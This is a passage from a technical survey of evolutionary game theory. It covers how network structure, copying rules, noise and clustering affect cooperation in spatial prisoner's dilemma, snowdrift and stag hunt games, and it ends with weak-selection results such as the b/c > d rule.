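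Full cooperation at a T above 1 is surprising, and errors help to produce it. A lone defector among cooperators earns 4T, more than anyone else, so a neighbour soon copies it. The two defectors then earn 3T each. If T is below 4/3, this is less than the 4 that the cooperators beside them earn, and one of the two soon switches back. Either one may switch, so the defector in effect wanders across the lattice. Wandering groups of defectors collide and merge, and an error sometimes eliminates one. Under best-neighbour copying, such defectors would never move.

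Near the upper threshold, cooperators live in small colonies among defectors. These colonies drift, split, merge and sometimes vanish.

Much of this range comes from self-play. In Szabó and Fáth's version without self-play, at K = 0.4, cooperators take over only when T is below 0.952, where the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, and they die out at T = 1.0728. At K = 0.1, they are already close to extinction at T = 1.036, compared with a threshold of 1.8472 with self-play.

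Physicists classify this kind of extinction as directed percolation. The same pattern appears in a simple epidemic model, where infected sites infect their neighbours and then recover. Cooperation corresponds to the infection. Just below the threshold, the share of cooperators is proportional to the 0.58 power of the distance from the threshold, so halving the distance removes about a third of the remaining cooperators. Many two-dimensional models share this exponent whatever their details, so finding it reveals little about the particular game. Close to the threshold, fluctuations become very large and very slow, so a small or short simulation can easily misplace the threshold. Games with more than two players may behave differently. *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas* (2026) finds, in an approximation that ignores positions, that the share of cooperators can jump to zero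 when some games involve three players.

### A benefit 48 times the cost

In Hauert and Szabó's simulations of the donation game, on a square lattice with four neighbours, no self-play and K = 0.1, cooperators vanished once r, the cost divided by the net benefit, passed 0.02112. The ratio b/c equals 1 + 1/r, so cooperation survived only if a gift was worth at least about 48 times what it cost the giver. (In their summary, Hauert and Szabó mention a factor of 20, which doesn't fit this threshold.) Under best-neighbour copying with eight neighbours, cooperators could advance across a straight border once b/c passed 4.

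For comparison, Hauert and Szabó cite Hamilton's rule from biology, under which natural selection favours helping a relative if the benefit exceeds the cost divided by the degree of relatedness. The benefit must therefore be more than twice the cost for siblings and more than eight times the cost for cousins. Having fixed neighbours on this lattice supports cooperation much less than being cousins does.

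Cooperators don't take over even when cooperation costs almost nothing. As r approaches 0, the average payoff is 0.635 of what full cooperation would bring. In the donation game this fraction equals the share of cooperators, so more than a third of the players still defect.

Cooperators survive over a far wider range if players may refuse to play. Hauert and Szabó added a third strategy, the loner, who takes a fixed payoff of 0.3 and forces its partner to do the same. Loners do better than pairs of defectors, cooperators do better than loners, and defectors exploit cooperators, so each strategy invades one of the others. Cooperators survived at every r on the square lattice. At r = 0.4, where b/c is only 3.5, the lattice settled at 27% cooperators, 23% defectors and 50% loners. In a well-mixed population, the same game ends with only loners.

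### The pair approximation and its error

Simulations near a threshold are slow, so researchers also try to calculate the result. The replicator equation tracks only the overall share of cooperators. The pair approximation also tracks the shares of each type of neighbouring pair: two cooperators, two defectors, or one of each.

Suppose 30% of players cooperate, and 20% of all neighbouring pairs consist of two cooperators. Then a cooperator's neighbour is also a cooperator with probability 0.2/0.3, or two thirds, rather than the 30% expected without clustering. The proportions of each type of pair therefore capture some of the clustering that lets cooperators survive.

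The calculation then considers a cooperator and a neighbouring defector, one of whom may copy the other. Each has three other neighbours, whose strategies determine the payoffs. The approximation treats these neighbours as independent of each other, so the probability that all three of the cooperator's other neighbours cooperate is (2/3)³, or about 30%. The calculation finds the probability of every possible combination of neighbours in the same way, works out both payoffs and the probability of copying for each, and uses these to get the average change in the pair shares. This gives two equations, and cooperators survive if the shares settle at values where some cooperators remain.

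For Hauert and Szabó's game, the method puts the threshold at r = 0.290, or a b/c of about 4.4. It correctly predicts that cooperators survive at some positive r, but it makes cooperation look about eleven times easier to sustain than it is.

Hauert and Szabó give two reasons. The approximation ignores loops of four players, which occur on a square lattice because some neighbours of the cooperator are also neighbours of the defector's neighbours. It also ignores longer-range correlations, which matter most near the threshold, where the surviving cooperators form small compact colonies.

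Short loops can't fully explain the pair approximation's errors. *Cooperation in noisy case* (Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki, 2006) studied random regular graphs, in which everyone has the same number of neighbours, drawn from anywhere in the population. Large graphs of this kind have almost no short loops, yet the pair approximation still gave poor thresholds, especially at low noise. Only a calculation that tracked clusters of eleven players reproduced the disappearance of cooperation as the noise approached zero. Tracking larger clusters also helps on the square lattice, where a nine-player version of the method gives a threshold of T = 1.0661 at K = 0.4, close to the simulated 1.0728.

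The pair approximation uses only the number of neighbours, so it gives the same answer for a square lattice and a random regular graph, but the simulations gave different results for the two. Hauert and Szabó were surprised to find that cooperators did significantly better on random regular graphs, although one would expect them to need local clusters. On networks where only some links were random, the result lay in between.

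Vukov and colleagues attribute this to how groups of cooperators grow. A group spreads along branches, and where two branches approach each other, the defector between them has cooperators on both sides and earns too much to be converted. Loops bring branches together, so this happens less often when there are fewer loops.

### When noise helps

On a square lattice, cooperators need some copying error to survive. Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki (2005), in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, varied the noise K with S at practically 0 and no self-play. Cooperators withstood the greatest temptation, about T = 1.08, when K was about 0.32. As K approached either zero or infinity, this threshold fell to 1, so in those limits cooperators could not survive in any prisoner's dilemma. Szabó and Fáth show the same effect at a fixed T of 1.03, where cooperators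 survive only if K lies between 0.084 and 1.151.

The kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles that touch at their corners, gives the opposite result. Everyone again has four neighbours, but the threshold is highest without noise, at T = 3/2, and falls steadily as noise increases.

The difference comes from the triangles. Suppose the three players of one triangle cooperate and everyone around them defects. Each cooperator earns 2, and each adjacent defector earns T. One of the cooperators also belongs to a second triangle, with two defectors. If one of those defectors copies the cooperator, the cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3, while the other defector has two and earns 2T. If T is below 3/2, the other defector is likely to copy too, which completes a new triangle of cooperators. Cooperation can therefore spread without anybody copying a poorer neighbour. On a square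 lattice, which has no triangles, the group grows with the help of occasional mistakes in which a defector copies a poorer cooperator.

Szabó, Vukov and their colleagues compared five networks in which everyone has four neighbours:

| Network | Clustering coefficient | Do touching triangles span the network? | Best noise level for cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | 0 | no | about 0.32 |
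| Random regular graph | 0 | no | about 0.37 |
| Groups of four joined by single links | 1/2 | no | much as on the square lattice |
| Kagome lattice | 1/3 | yes | as low as possible |
| Triangles joined at random | 1/3 | yes | as low as possible |

Szabó and colleagues conjecture that the result depends on whether touching triangles form a path across the whole network. Triangular lattices and square lattices with eight neighbours fit this conjecture, but a line on which players interact with their two nearest neighbours on each side is an exception. The clustering coefficient, the probability that two neighbours of a player are also neighbours of each other, doesn't predict the result, since it is highest in the network of separate groups, where cooperators still need noise. Once K exceeds about 0.4, triangles lose their advantage, and the plain random regular graph is the best of the five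 networks for cooperators.

A result obtained at a single noise level may therefore hold only at that level. *Long-range social pressure and the evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks* (2026), for instance, still uses K = 0.1. On a square lattice with T = 1.03, this is close to the lowest K at which cooperators survive.

The outcome also depends on the game. In a public goods game, players pay into a common pot, which is multiplied and shared equally. *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game* (2026) reports that on a network with four neighbours each, cooperators need a multiplier of at least 2.5 without noise, rising towards 5 as noise increases.

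Errors can also help cooperation under best-neighbour copying. In *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) simulated players on a lattice, each with eight neighbours, who used best-neighbour copying most of the time and proportional imitation otherwise. With T = 1.1 and S = −0.7, either rule alone led to full defection, but a wide range of mixtures led to almost full cooperation.

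Payoffs at the border again explain this. On a straight border a cooperator earns 2.9 and a defector 3.3, so cooperators can't advance under best-neighbour copying. Proportional imitation occasionally makes the border uneven. A cooperator with six cooperating neighbours then earns 4.6, more than the 4.4 of a defector who touches four cooperators, and best-neighbour copying quickly spreads the advance along the border. If T is above 4/3, uneven borders help defectors instead, because a defector who touches six cooperators earns more than 8, the payoff of a cooperator surrounded by cooperators.

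### Copying the noise level or the rule itself

In the simulations described so far, the modeller chose the noise level, K, but Szabó, Szolnoki and Vukov (2009) let it evolve in *Selection of dynamical rules in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma games*. Each player started with its own K. When a player compared itself with a neighbour, it made two separate draws with the same probability, one for copying the neighbour's strategy and one for copying the neighbour's K.

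The population always settled on one noise level, even where cooperators and defectors continued to coexist. On the square lattice this level was close to, but not equal to, the one that gives the most cooperation. *Selection of noise level in strategy adoption for spatial social dilemmas* (Szolnoki, Vukov and Szabó, 2009), a fuller study, found that in the prisoner's dilemma the winning level was always somewhat too low to maximise cooperation. On the kagome lattice, when T was above about 1.18, the winner was the lowest available noise level, which is also roughly the best level for cooperators. At T = 1.1 either a level near zero or 0.212 could win, and 0.212 won if the population started with levels from the whole range.

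This selection works only while both strategies are present. If cooperators cannot survive at any of the initial noise levels, they soon die out and everyone earns nothing. Chance then determines which noise level takes over.

The update rule that spreads through copying can be bad for cooperation. In *Evolving learning rules and emergence of cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, Moyano and Sánchez (2008) set pairs of rules against each other on a square lattice with four neighbours and S = 0. The rules were best-neighbour copying, proportional imitation and a version of the death-birth rule, which they call the Moran rule. Players who copied a neighbour's strategy also copied its rule. Proportional imitation generally won, although cooperators die out at any T above 1 when everyone uses it, whereas they survive up to T = 3/2 under best-neighbour copying.

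Moyano and Sánchez suspect that proportional imitation wins largely because its users seldom change anything, including their rule. To test this, they let death-birth players update only once every 100 rounds, and these players displaced the proportional imitators. But when they mixed slow and normal best-neighbour copiers, the normal ones never disappeared, so update speed is not the only factor.

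Cardillo, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2010), in *Coevolution of strategies and update rules in the Prisoner's Dilemma game*, repeated the contest on random networks and on networks where a few players have very many neighbours. Proportional imitation displaced the death-birth rule on all of them, but some best-neighbour copiers survived against proportional imitation. On random networks with T around 1.3, these survivors were the main cooperators, and the proportional imitators around them defected. Cardillo and colleagues did not include Fermi copying, so the finding that evolving noise tends to settle near the best level for cooperation still covers only one family of rules on two lattices.

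## Simulations compared across copying rules, games and networks

Cooperators did well in Nowak and May's model, which used best-neighbour copying with eight neighbours, but barely survived in Hauert and Szabó's, which used Fermi copying with four. The two models also used different games, so we can't tell from comparing them which of these differences mattered. Many other simulations are just as hard to compare, because each used one network and one copying rule and varied only the temptation T.

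Roca and colleagues tested timing as part of a larger comparison in which they changed one thing at a time. They ran the same 1,681 games under several copying rules on lattices with four, six and eight neighbours, and on random networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours as on the lattice. A player on such a network still meets the same few players in every round, but its links can lead anywhere in the population. If a lattice produces more cooperation than the matching random network, the cause must be the spatial arrangement, since players have the same number of fixed neighbours on both.

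Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez averaged the final share of cooperators over each game's full range of S and T, and the published version of their study (2009) reports these averages. The table below converts them to percentages, and each cell gives the results for four, six and eight neighbours in that order. Half the players cooperated at the start. For a well-mixed population with the same start, the replicator equation gives an average of 50% in both the stag hunt and the snowdrift game, and 0% in the prisoner's dilemma.

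| Copying rule | Network | Stag hunt | Snowdrift | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-neighbour copying | lattice | 88, 98, 95 | 48, 73, 61 | 15, 36, 20 |
| Best-neighbour copying | random | 84, 91, 91 | 45, 45, 43 | 10, 9, 7 |
| Proportional imitation | lattice | 68, 82, 83 | 39, 40, 41 | 0.5, 3.4, 3.8 |
| Proportional imitation | random | 62, 58, 56 | 43, 44, 44 | 1.2, 1.4, 1.2 |
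| Moran-like copying | lattice | 61, 60, 60 | 52, 51, 50 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 |
| Moran-like copying | random | 47, 48, 49 | 52, 51, 50 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, lattices help cooperators substantially only under best-neighbour copying. With eight neighbours, average cooperation is 20% under that rule, about 4% under proportional imitation and 0.05% under Moran-like copying. These averages weight harsh and mild games equally, so an average of 4% can include a good deal of cooperation in the small region where T is barely above 1 and S barely below 0. Results from that region are weak evidence about the prisoner's dilemma in general.

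The Moran-like figures may be so low partly because Roca and colleagues add a constant to every payoff to avoid negative values. With S = −0.5 and eight neighbours, this constant is 4. Neighbours who earned 2 and 3 then count as 6 and 7, so a player is only 17% more likely to copy the richer one than the poorer one, instead of 50%.

Under best-neighbour copying, cooperators do better with six neighbours than with eight because they can advance at a straight border with defectors in more games. With six neighbours, a border cooperator has four cooperating neighbours and earns 4 + 2S, while a border defector has two and earns 2T. Cooperators therefore advance if T − S is below 2, compared with 5/3 for eight neighbours. This condition holds in half of the prisoner's dilemmas in the square, compared with two ninths for eight neighbours. Average cooperation is still only 36%, probably because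 a defector with four cooperating neighbours earns more than any cooperator can once T is above 3/2.

In the stag hunt, every lattice produces more cooperation than the well-mixed population under all three rules, with averages from 60% to 98%. Roca and colleagues conclude that this is the game in which spatial structure reliably helps cooperation. With eight neighbours and best-neighbour copying, the boundary between full cooperation and full defection stays in the same place whether a third, half or two thirds of players cooperate at the start. A two-by-three block of cooperators is enough to start the spread, and a large random population almost always contains one. Under proportional imitation, the boundary moves with the starting share, though the lattice increased cooperation in all three cases.

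### The contradiction over the snowdrift game

In 1996 Killingback and Doebeli simulated the hawk–dove game, which is equivalent to the snowdrift game, and found that a lattice increased cooperation. In 2004 Hauert and Doebeli reported that a lattice usually reduced it. Their result was surprising because the snowdrift game is more favourable to cooperators than the prisoner's dilemma, in which lattices were thought to promote cooperation.

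Hauert and Doebeli set S = 2 − T, which makes the well-mixed share of cooperators 2 − T. They attributed the loss of cooperation to the shape of the clusters. In a snowdrift game, players do better by doing the opposite of their neighbours, so cooperators form thin filaments instead of compact blocks. EvoLudo, Hauert's website of interactive simulations, shows this with a broad stripe of cooperators surrounded by defectors. The stripe grows branches into the defectors' territory, some of which break off. Defectors then invade along the ragged border until only a skeleton of cooperators remains.

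Roca and colleagues doubt that this explains why lattices seemed to help cooperation in one game and harm it in the other. Nowak and May's game, with S = 0, lies exactly on the border between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. Something would have to change abruptly at that border for clusters to behave so differently on either side, but the payoffs and equilibria don't change abruptly there.

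Nowak and May, like Killingback and Doebeli, used best-neighbour copying, while Hauert and Doebeli used proportional imitation. When Roca and colleagues ran Hauert and Doebeli's games with eight neighbours, the lattice increased cooperation at low T and reduced it at high T under both rules. The effect switched from an increase to a reduction at about T = 1.7 under best-neighbour copying and at about T = 1.15 under proportional imitation. At T = 1.6 and S = 0.4, where a well-mixed population settles at 40% cooperators, the same lattice therefore raises that share under best-neighbour copying and lowers it under proportional imitation.

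According to EvoLudo, players in the spatial snowdrift model compare themselves with all their neighbours, not just one. This doesn't affect the explanation, because Roca and colleagues also tested that variant of proportional imitation and found only small differences.

Under proportional imitation with eight neighbours, the snowdrift average falls from 50% to 44% on the random network and to 41% on the lattice. More than half of the loss on the lattice therefore comes from having a few fixed neighbours, regardless of where they are.

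EvoLudo calls the contrast between the two games "very robust" because it persists when the timing or the lattice's shape changes. The contrast doesn't persist when the copying rule changes. Hauert's 2002 survey made a similar claim of robustness. Roca and colleagues object to the survey's short runs. They also point out that it compared lattices only with well-mixed populations, so it could not separate the effect of space from the effect of having few neighbours.

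Hauert kept the runs short so that the lattice's limited size would not influence the patterns. Roca and colleagues answer that clusters of cooperators in a stag hunt can take a long time to fill the lattice, and a run that stops early misses the outcome. They argue that the only way to test whether size matters is to use a larger lattice.

The two sides disagree less about the prisoner's dilemma than this exchange suggests. Hauert claimed a benefit for a small range of payoffs, and the averages under proportional imitation show a small benefit. The averages contradict only the claim that the copying rule hardly matters, since with eight neighbours best-neighbour copying produces five times as much cooperation as proportional imitation.

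### What triangles do

Roca and colleagues attribute most of the difference between lattices and random networks to clustering. The clustering coefficient is the fraction of pairs of a player's neighbours who are also neighbours of each other. On a lattice where each player has eight neighbours, it is 12 out of 28, or about 0.43. With six neighbours it is 6 out of 15, or 0.4, and with four it is 0. Large random networks have almost no clustering.

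Clustering can help cooperation, for example in a stag hunt with S = −0.65 and T = 0.65. A well-mixed population needs more than 65% cooperators to reach full cooperation in this game, so one that starts at 50% ends in full defection. From the same start, proportional imitation on the lattice with eight neighbours leads to full cooperation.

In a random arrangement with half the players cooperating, about one cooperator in seven has at least six cooperating neighbours. This share of 75% or more is above the tipping point, so these cooperators tend to earn more than the defectors around them. Cooperators with too few cooperating neighbours disappear in the first rounds, while those with enough begin to convert their neighbours.

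Triangles then keep cooperation spreading. A defector that copies a cooperator usually shares some neighbours with it, and many of these already cooperate. At a straight border where each player has eight neighbours, a defector that switches starts with three cooperating neighbours. Where each player has four, it starts with only one, the player it copied, so it is much more likely to switch back.

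In the snowdrift game, the same clustering reduces cooperation. Once a neighbourhood contains more than the equilibrium share of cooperators, defectors there earn more and cooperators copy them, so clusters break up soon after they form. Roca and colleagues reason that players stop switching when their own neighbourhood reaches the equilibrium share, which leaves the share in the whole population lower because cooperators are clustered together. Cooperation falls less than it rises in the stag hunt because clusters never grow large enough for the effect to build up.

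To test this explanation, they rewired each link with probability 1% on lattices with eight neighbours. This creates a small-world network, where a few long links connect all players in a few steps but most triangles remain. Under every rule, the final level of cooperation was almost the same as on the original lattice, although the population settled faster. The triangles must therefore matter more to the outcome than the long distances across a lattice.

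Clustering also helps to reconcile two earlier studies. Cohen, Riolo and Axelrod (2001) used lattices in which each player had four neighbours, which have no triangles and so no clustering. They found that random networks supported cooperation as well as these lattices did, and concluded that meeting the same partners again was what mattered. Ifti and colleagues later used lattices with eight neighbours, which do have triangles, and concluded that clustering was the decisive factor.

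But clustering can't be the whole explanation. Under Moran-like copying in the stag hunt, the gap between lattice and random network is largest, 61% against 47%, with four neighbours, where the lattice has no triangles either. Some other feature of the lattice, perhaps its loops of four players, must help there. In the prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours and proportional imitation, the random network does slightly better than the lattice, as it did under Fermi copying in Hauert and Szabó's donation game. Roca and colleagues also acknowledge that groups of four joined by single links are an exception, because they have many triangles but behave like a square lattice. They limit their claim to networks that look the same from every position.

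The effect of clustering also depends on how strongly players respond to payoffs, which β sets in the Fermi copying rule. With eight neighbours and β = 10, the results resemble those of proportional imitation. At β = 1 and β = 0.1, the lattice makes less difference, and its effects on the stag hunt and the snowdrift game become more alike.

### Networks with hubs

On the lattices and random networks in the table, everyone has the same number of neighbours. Santos and Pacheco (2005) drew attention to scale-free networks, where most players have few neighbours and a few, called hubs, have very many. Under proportional imitation, players cooperate much more on these networks than on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours.

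In a snowdrift game with T = 1.5 and S = 0.5, a hub with 40 neighbours, half of whom cooperate, earns 30 whether it cooperates (20 × 1 + 20 × 0.5) or defects (20 × 1.5). A player with four neighbours can earn at most 6. If such a player compares itself with the hub under proportional imitation, it copies the hub with a probability of at least 40%, whichever strategy the hub uses.

If the hub defects, its high payoff leads its neighbours to copy it one after another, and its payoff then falls towards 0. If it cooperates, its neighbours become cooperators and its payoff rises towards 40. Over time, hubs therefore tend to become cooperators and stay that way, and the players around them do the same.

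This works best when S is positive. A cooperating hub whose 40 neighbours all defect still earns 20 in this example, so others keep copying it. With S = −0.5 it would lose 20, and no ordinary player would want to copy it. This fits Roca and colleagues' finding that hubs help mainly in the snowdrift game, where the benefit is quite robust to changes in the copying rule and the number of links. In the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, the benefit is limited and depends heavily on the rule. Under best-neighbour copying, hubs reduce cooperation in the stag hunt, and in the prisoner's dilemma moderately uneven random networks produce more cooperation than even or scale-free ones.

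The advantage of hubs also depends on adding up each player's payoffs from all its neighbours. If players compared average payoffs per neighbour instead, the hub in the example would score 0.75 with either strategy, while a defector with four cooperating neighbours would score 1.5. Players would no longer be worth copying just because they had many neighbours, so most of the gain from hubs should disappear.

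Summing also makes the results sensitive to adding a constant to every payoff, which is harmless on a lattice. If every payoff rises by 1, a player with 40 neighbours gains 40 and a player with four gains only 4, so adding a constant favours hubs and subtracting a constant penalises them. When Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues had people play a prisoner's dilemma, hubs made no difference to cooperation (*Heterogeneous Networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoners Dilemma*).

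### Populations with several copying rules

Mixing two copying rules can produce more cooperation than either rule alone. Roca and colleagues found this for best-neighbour copying and proportional imitation at T = 1.1 and S = −0.7, and it also holds for many other games. On a lattice with eight neighbours, pure best-neighbour copying leads to cooperation if T − S < 5/3. Adding a small amount of proportional imitation changes the condition to 2T − S < 3, provided T is below 4/3. For T just above 1, cooperation can then survive with S close to −1, whereas pure best-neighbour copying needs S above about −2/3.

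The second rule doesn't have to take payoffs into account. Roca and colleagues obtained the same kind of improvement when players occasionally copied a random neighbour. The second rule only has to disturb the borders of clusters more slowly than best-neighbour copying repairs them. Mixing rules also helped on scale-free networks, although the size of the benefit there depended strongly on whether players updated at the same time.

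In those simulations, any player could use either rule at any update. Cardillo and colleagues let players copy a neighbour's rule along with its strategy, and found similar benefits on scale-free networks with S = 0. Best-neighbour copying alone produces less cooperation on these networks than proportional imitation alone, though it usually produces more on lattices. When both rules were present at the start and some best-neighbour copiers survived, cooperation was higher than under either rule alone.

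They also mixed best-neighbour copiers with players using the death-birth rule. On random networks, all the cooperators came to use best-neighbour copying and all the defectors the death-birth rule, and there was less cooperation than in populations of only best-neighbour copiers. But on scale-free networks, populations that started with roughly 40% to 80% best-neighbour copiers ended up with more cooperation than populations made up entirely of them. This benefit persisted even when the death-birth players died out, so it didn't require a permanent mixture of rules.

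### Players who work out their best reply

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who works out its best reply always defects, whatever its neighbours do and however the network connects them. Cooperation in this game therefore depends on players who copy a successful cooperator without checking whether cooperating would benefit them too.

Networks could matter more in the other games, because the best reply depends on what the neighbours do. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, simulated players who look at their neighbours' last moves and switch to whichever strategy would have earned more. Each player had a 10% chance of doing this each round, because if everyone reacts at once, the population can alternate between full cooperation and full defection. When half the players started as cooperators, the outcomes on lattices and on random, small-world and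 scale-free networks were practically the same as in a well-mixed population.

Sysi-Aho and colleagues (2005) had earlier run Hauert and Doebeli's snowdrift games with best replies. Compared with a well-mixed population, the lattice reduced cooperation at low T and increased it at high T, the opposite of the pattern under copying. Roca and colleagues reproduced this result and found that the gains and losses cancel out over the whole range of snowdrift games.

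They found one clear exception, in stag hunts on lattices where cooperators and defectors don't start in equal numbers. With S = −0.6 and T = 0.2, the tipping point in a well-mixed population is about 43% cooperators, so a population that starts with one third cooperators ends in full defection. On a lattice where each player has eight neighbours, one of their runs from the same starting share ended in full cooperation.

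The shape of the borders explains the difference. A defector at a straight border has three cooperating neighbours out of eight (37.5%), which is below the tipping point, so it keeps defecting. Where the border has a step, the defector in the corner has four (50%) and switches. This moves the step along the border, so the next defector is now in the corner and switches too. Some runs stop in a mixed state because no steps remain, but this becomes rare on larger lattices.

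Whether a step advances or retreats depends only on whether the tipping point is below or above 50%, so the starting share matters far less than in a well-mixed population. If one third cooperate at the start, lattices lead to cooperation in about twice as many stag hunts as a well-mixed population does. For the same reason, lattices reduce cooperation if two thirds cooperate at the start. The effect does not depend on triangles, since it also appears on lattices with four neighbours.

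Roca and colleagues suggest that real economic decisions may be closer to best replies than to copying. If so, the network effects found under copying would have little relevance to those decisions.

### Mixing innovators with imitators

In *Heterogeneous update mechanisms in evolutionary games*, Amaral and Javarone (2018) simulated populations containing both imitators and innovators, with each player's type fixed throughout. Imitators used Fermi copying with a noise of 0.1. Innovators compared their payoff with what they would have earned by playing the other strategy against the same neighbours. They switched with a probability given by the same formula, so they usually chose the better-paying strategy but sometimes made mistakes.

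On a square lattice with S = 0 and T above 1.04, where cooperators die out among pure imitators, a population of innovators cooperated most. Best replies usually lead to defection, but with S = 0 a player earns 0 against a defector whether it cooperates or defects, so an innovator whose four neighbours all defect chooses at random. With one cooperating neighbour and T = 1.05, a defector loses only 0.05 by switching to cooperation, and it switches 38% of the time. If S were −0.5, a defector among defectors would lose 2 by switching, and the probability would be about two in a billion. Noisy best replies therefore support cooperation only very close to the edge of the prisoner's dilemma.

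Some mixtures of imitators and innovators cooperated less than a population of either kind alone when T was between about 0.8 and 1.04. At T = 1, the share of defecting imitators was highest when 20% of players were innovators. Imitators protect cooperation by forming compact clusters, while innovators cooperate in scattered positions. In a mixed population, innovators break up the clusters, and the imitators around them copy the defectors who profit. Amaral and Javarone found the same drop in cooperation on a triangular lattice for T between 0.95 and 1.25, and on random and scale-free networks around T = 1.

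### Copying attitudes instead of actions

In *Imitating emotions instead of strategies in spatial games elevates social welfare*, Szolnoki, Xie and colleagues (2011) simulated players who copy two probabilities of cooperating instead of a fixed strategy. The first applies to neighbours who earn no more than the player, and they interpret it as goodwill or charity. The second applies to neighbours who earn more, and a low value represents envy. Players sat on a square lattice with four neighbours each and copied the two probabilities separately, using Fermi copying with K = 0.5. Every run ended with the whole population sharing the same pair of values.

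In almost all snowdrift games, players ended up always cooperating with poorer neighbours. Unless T was only slightly above 1, they also never cooperated with richer ones. When they did both, half of all actions were cooperative, and players who mostly cooperated alternated with players who mostly defected in a checkerboard pattern, even though all of them had the same attitude.

In the stag hunt, full cooperation extended to somewhat higher T and lower S than when players copied strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, players cooperated with poorer neighbours almost regardless of T, as long as S was not too low. They cooperated with richer neighbours only when both the temptation and the risk were small.

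Szolnoki and colleagues describe the division of roles in the snowdrift game as the best arrangement for the population, but this holds only when S + T is greater than 2, because a cooperator and a defector together earn S + T, while two cooperators earn 2. In Hauert and Doebeli's games, S + T is 2, so both pairs earn the same total.

Besides changing what players copy, the model lets a player cooperate with one neighbour and defect against another in the same round, whereas the other simulations make it treat all its neighbours alike. Some of the extra cooperation may come from this difference alone. Testing this would require a version in which players can treat neighbours differently but take no account of who is richer.

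## Mathematical proofs for weak selection

Each simulation covers only the payoffs, networks and noise levels used in it. Under weak selection, players copy almost at random, and mathematicians can calculate the outcome for whole families of networks at once. Chance almost entirely determines where cooperators and defectors sit on the network, but payoffs add a small bias, and the proofs establish whether it favours cooperators or defectors.

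The usual test is whether a lone cooperator has a higher fixation probability than a lone defector, and the difference can be small. Suppose 100 players, each with four neighbours, play a donation game under the death-birth rule, and a donor gives up 1 for the recipient to gain 5. If players average their payoffs over their neighbours and the intensity of selection is 0.01, a lone cooperator takes over with a probability of about 1.085%, and a lone defector with about 0.915%. Both probabilities would be 1% without selection.

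### The benefit must exceed the number of neighbours

Ohtsuki and colleagues studied the donation game on large networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, d. Under the death-birth rule, selection favours cooperators if b/c, the ratio of a gift's benefit to its cost, is greater than d. Under Moran-like copying, the ratio must be greater than d + 2. With four neighbours each, the benefit must therefore be more than four times the cost under the death-birth rule and more than six times the cost under Moran-like copying.

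They also tried birth-death updating, in which a player reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. Under this rule, selection never favours cooperators, however large the benefit. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, showed that Fermi copying behaves the same way as birth-death updating under weak selection, so it never favours cooperators either.

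These results come from the pair approximation, except on a ring, where a lone cooperator's descendants always form one unbroken cluster, which makes an exact calculation easy. In the death-birth case, a player drops its strategy, and a cooperator and a defector among its neighbours compete to be copied. Giving to its d neighbours lowers the cooperator's payoff by dc. Each competitor receives b from every cooperator among its d − 1 other neighbours, and under the pair approximation the cooperator has, on average, exactly one more of these than the defector. The cooperator's payoff is therefore higher by b − dc on average, which is positive if b/c exceeds d.

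Under Fermi copying, the competing cooperator and defector are neighbours. The cooperator still has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector does, but the defector also receives a gift from the cooperator it competes with. Both therefore receive the same number of gifts on average, and only the cooperator loses payoff by giving, so raising the benefit b doesn't help cooperation.

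Ohtsuki and colleagues checked the rule with a million simulated runs per setting, in populations of 100 and 500. They found that b/c > d was necessary but not quite sufficient, and that it fitted better in the larger population. An exact formula, which mathematicians first derived for networks that look the same from every position and later for all networks with equal degrees, explains the gap. In a population of N players, b/c must exceed

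d(N − 2)/(N − 2d).

With ten neighbours each, the critical benefit-to-cost ratio is 12.25 for 100 players and about 10.4 for 500. If everyone is linked to half the population or more, no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation. For large populations the exact formula agrees with the pair approximation, whose estimate of Hauert and Szabó's threshold was off by a factor of eleven under much stronger selection.

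The rule also works fairly well on random and scale-free networks if d is the average number of neighbours. Ohtsuki and colleagues suggested testing it on people, which experimenters later did.

### Competing with neighbours or with neighbours' neighbours

The exact proofs use random walks. Start at a cooperator, step to a random neighbour, then to a random neighbour of that player, and so on. Let xₙ be the chance that the player reached after n steps cooperates. This player pays c if it cooperates and receives b from a neighbour who cooperates, so its expected payoff, averaged over its neighbours, is

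uₙ = −c xₙ + b xₙ₊₁.

Under Fermi copying, a cooperator competes with its neighbours, so it needs u₀ > u₁. Under the death-birth rule, it competes with players two steps away, because the competitors are both neighbours of the player who is choosing, so it needs u₀ > u₂.

Tracing the copying backwards gives the chances xₙ. Each player got its strategy from a neighbour, who got it from one of its own neighbours, and so on. Going back in time, two players' lines of descent move across the network until they meet at a common source. The longer the lines take to meet, the more likely the two players are to differ. With 100 players and four neighbours each, the expected meeting times for the two ends of a walk of one, two and three steps are in the ratio 99 : 98 : 122.

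The times for one and two steps are almost equal because players copy their strategies from neighbours, so a cooperator's neighbour is about as likely to cooperate as that neighbour's neighbours are. The time for three steps is longer because a two-step walk returns to its starting point one time in four, and the third step then takes it away again.

These numbers are enough to compare the rules. Since 1 − xₙ is proportional to the meeting time, u₀ − u₁ is proportional to −99c − b, which is negative for any positive benefit and becomes more negative as the benefit grows. But u₀ − u₂ is proportional to −98c + 23b, which is positive once b/c exceeds 98/23, or about 4.26. A cooperator's neighbour has similar surroundings and also receives the cooperator's gift. Players two steps apart share fewer of each other's gifts, so a cooperator in a cluster can earn more than a player two steps away.

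*Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* shows that the condition for cooperation depends on which step payoffs affect, not on whether birth or death comes first. The study compares four update rules on networks with weighted links, including all those where everyone has the same number of equal links. In two of the rules, the first player is picked at random and payoffs then affect a choice among its neighbours. Both give the death-birth condition, whether the neighbours compete to be copied or to avoid being replaced. In the other two, payoffs affect the first pick, which is made from the whole population, and the second player is a random neighbour of the first. The condition is then the same as in a well-mixed population, where cooperation is never favoured.

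### One formula for three rules

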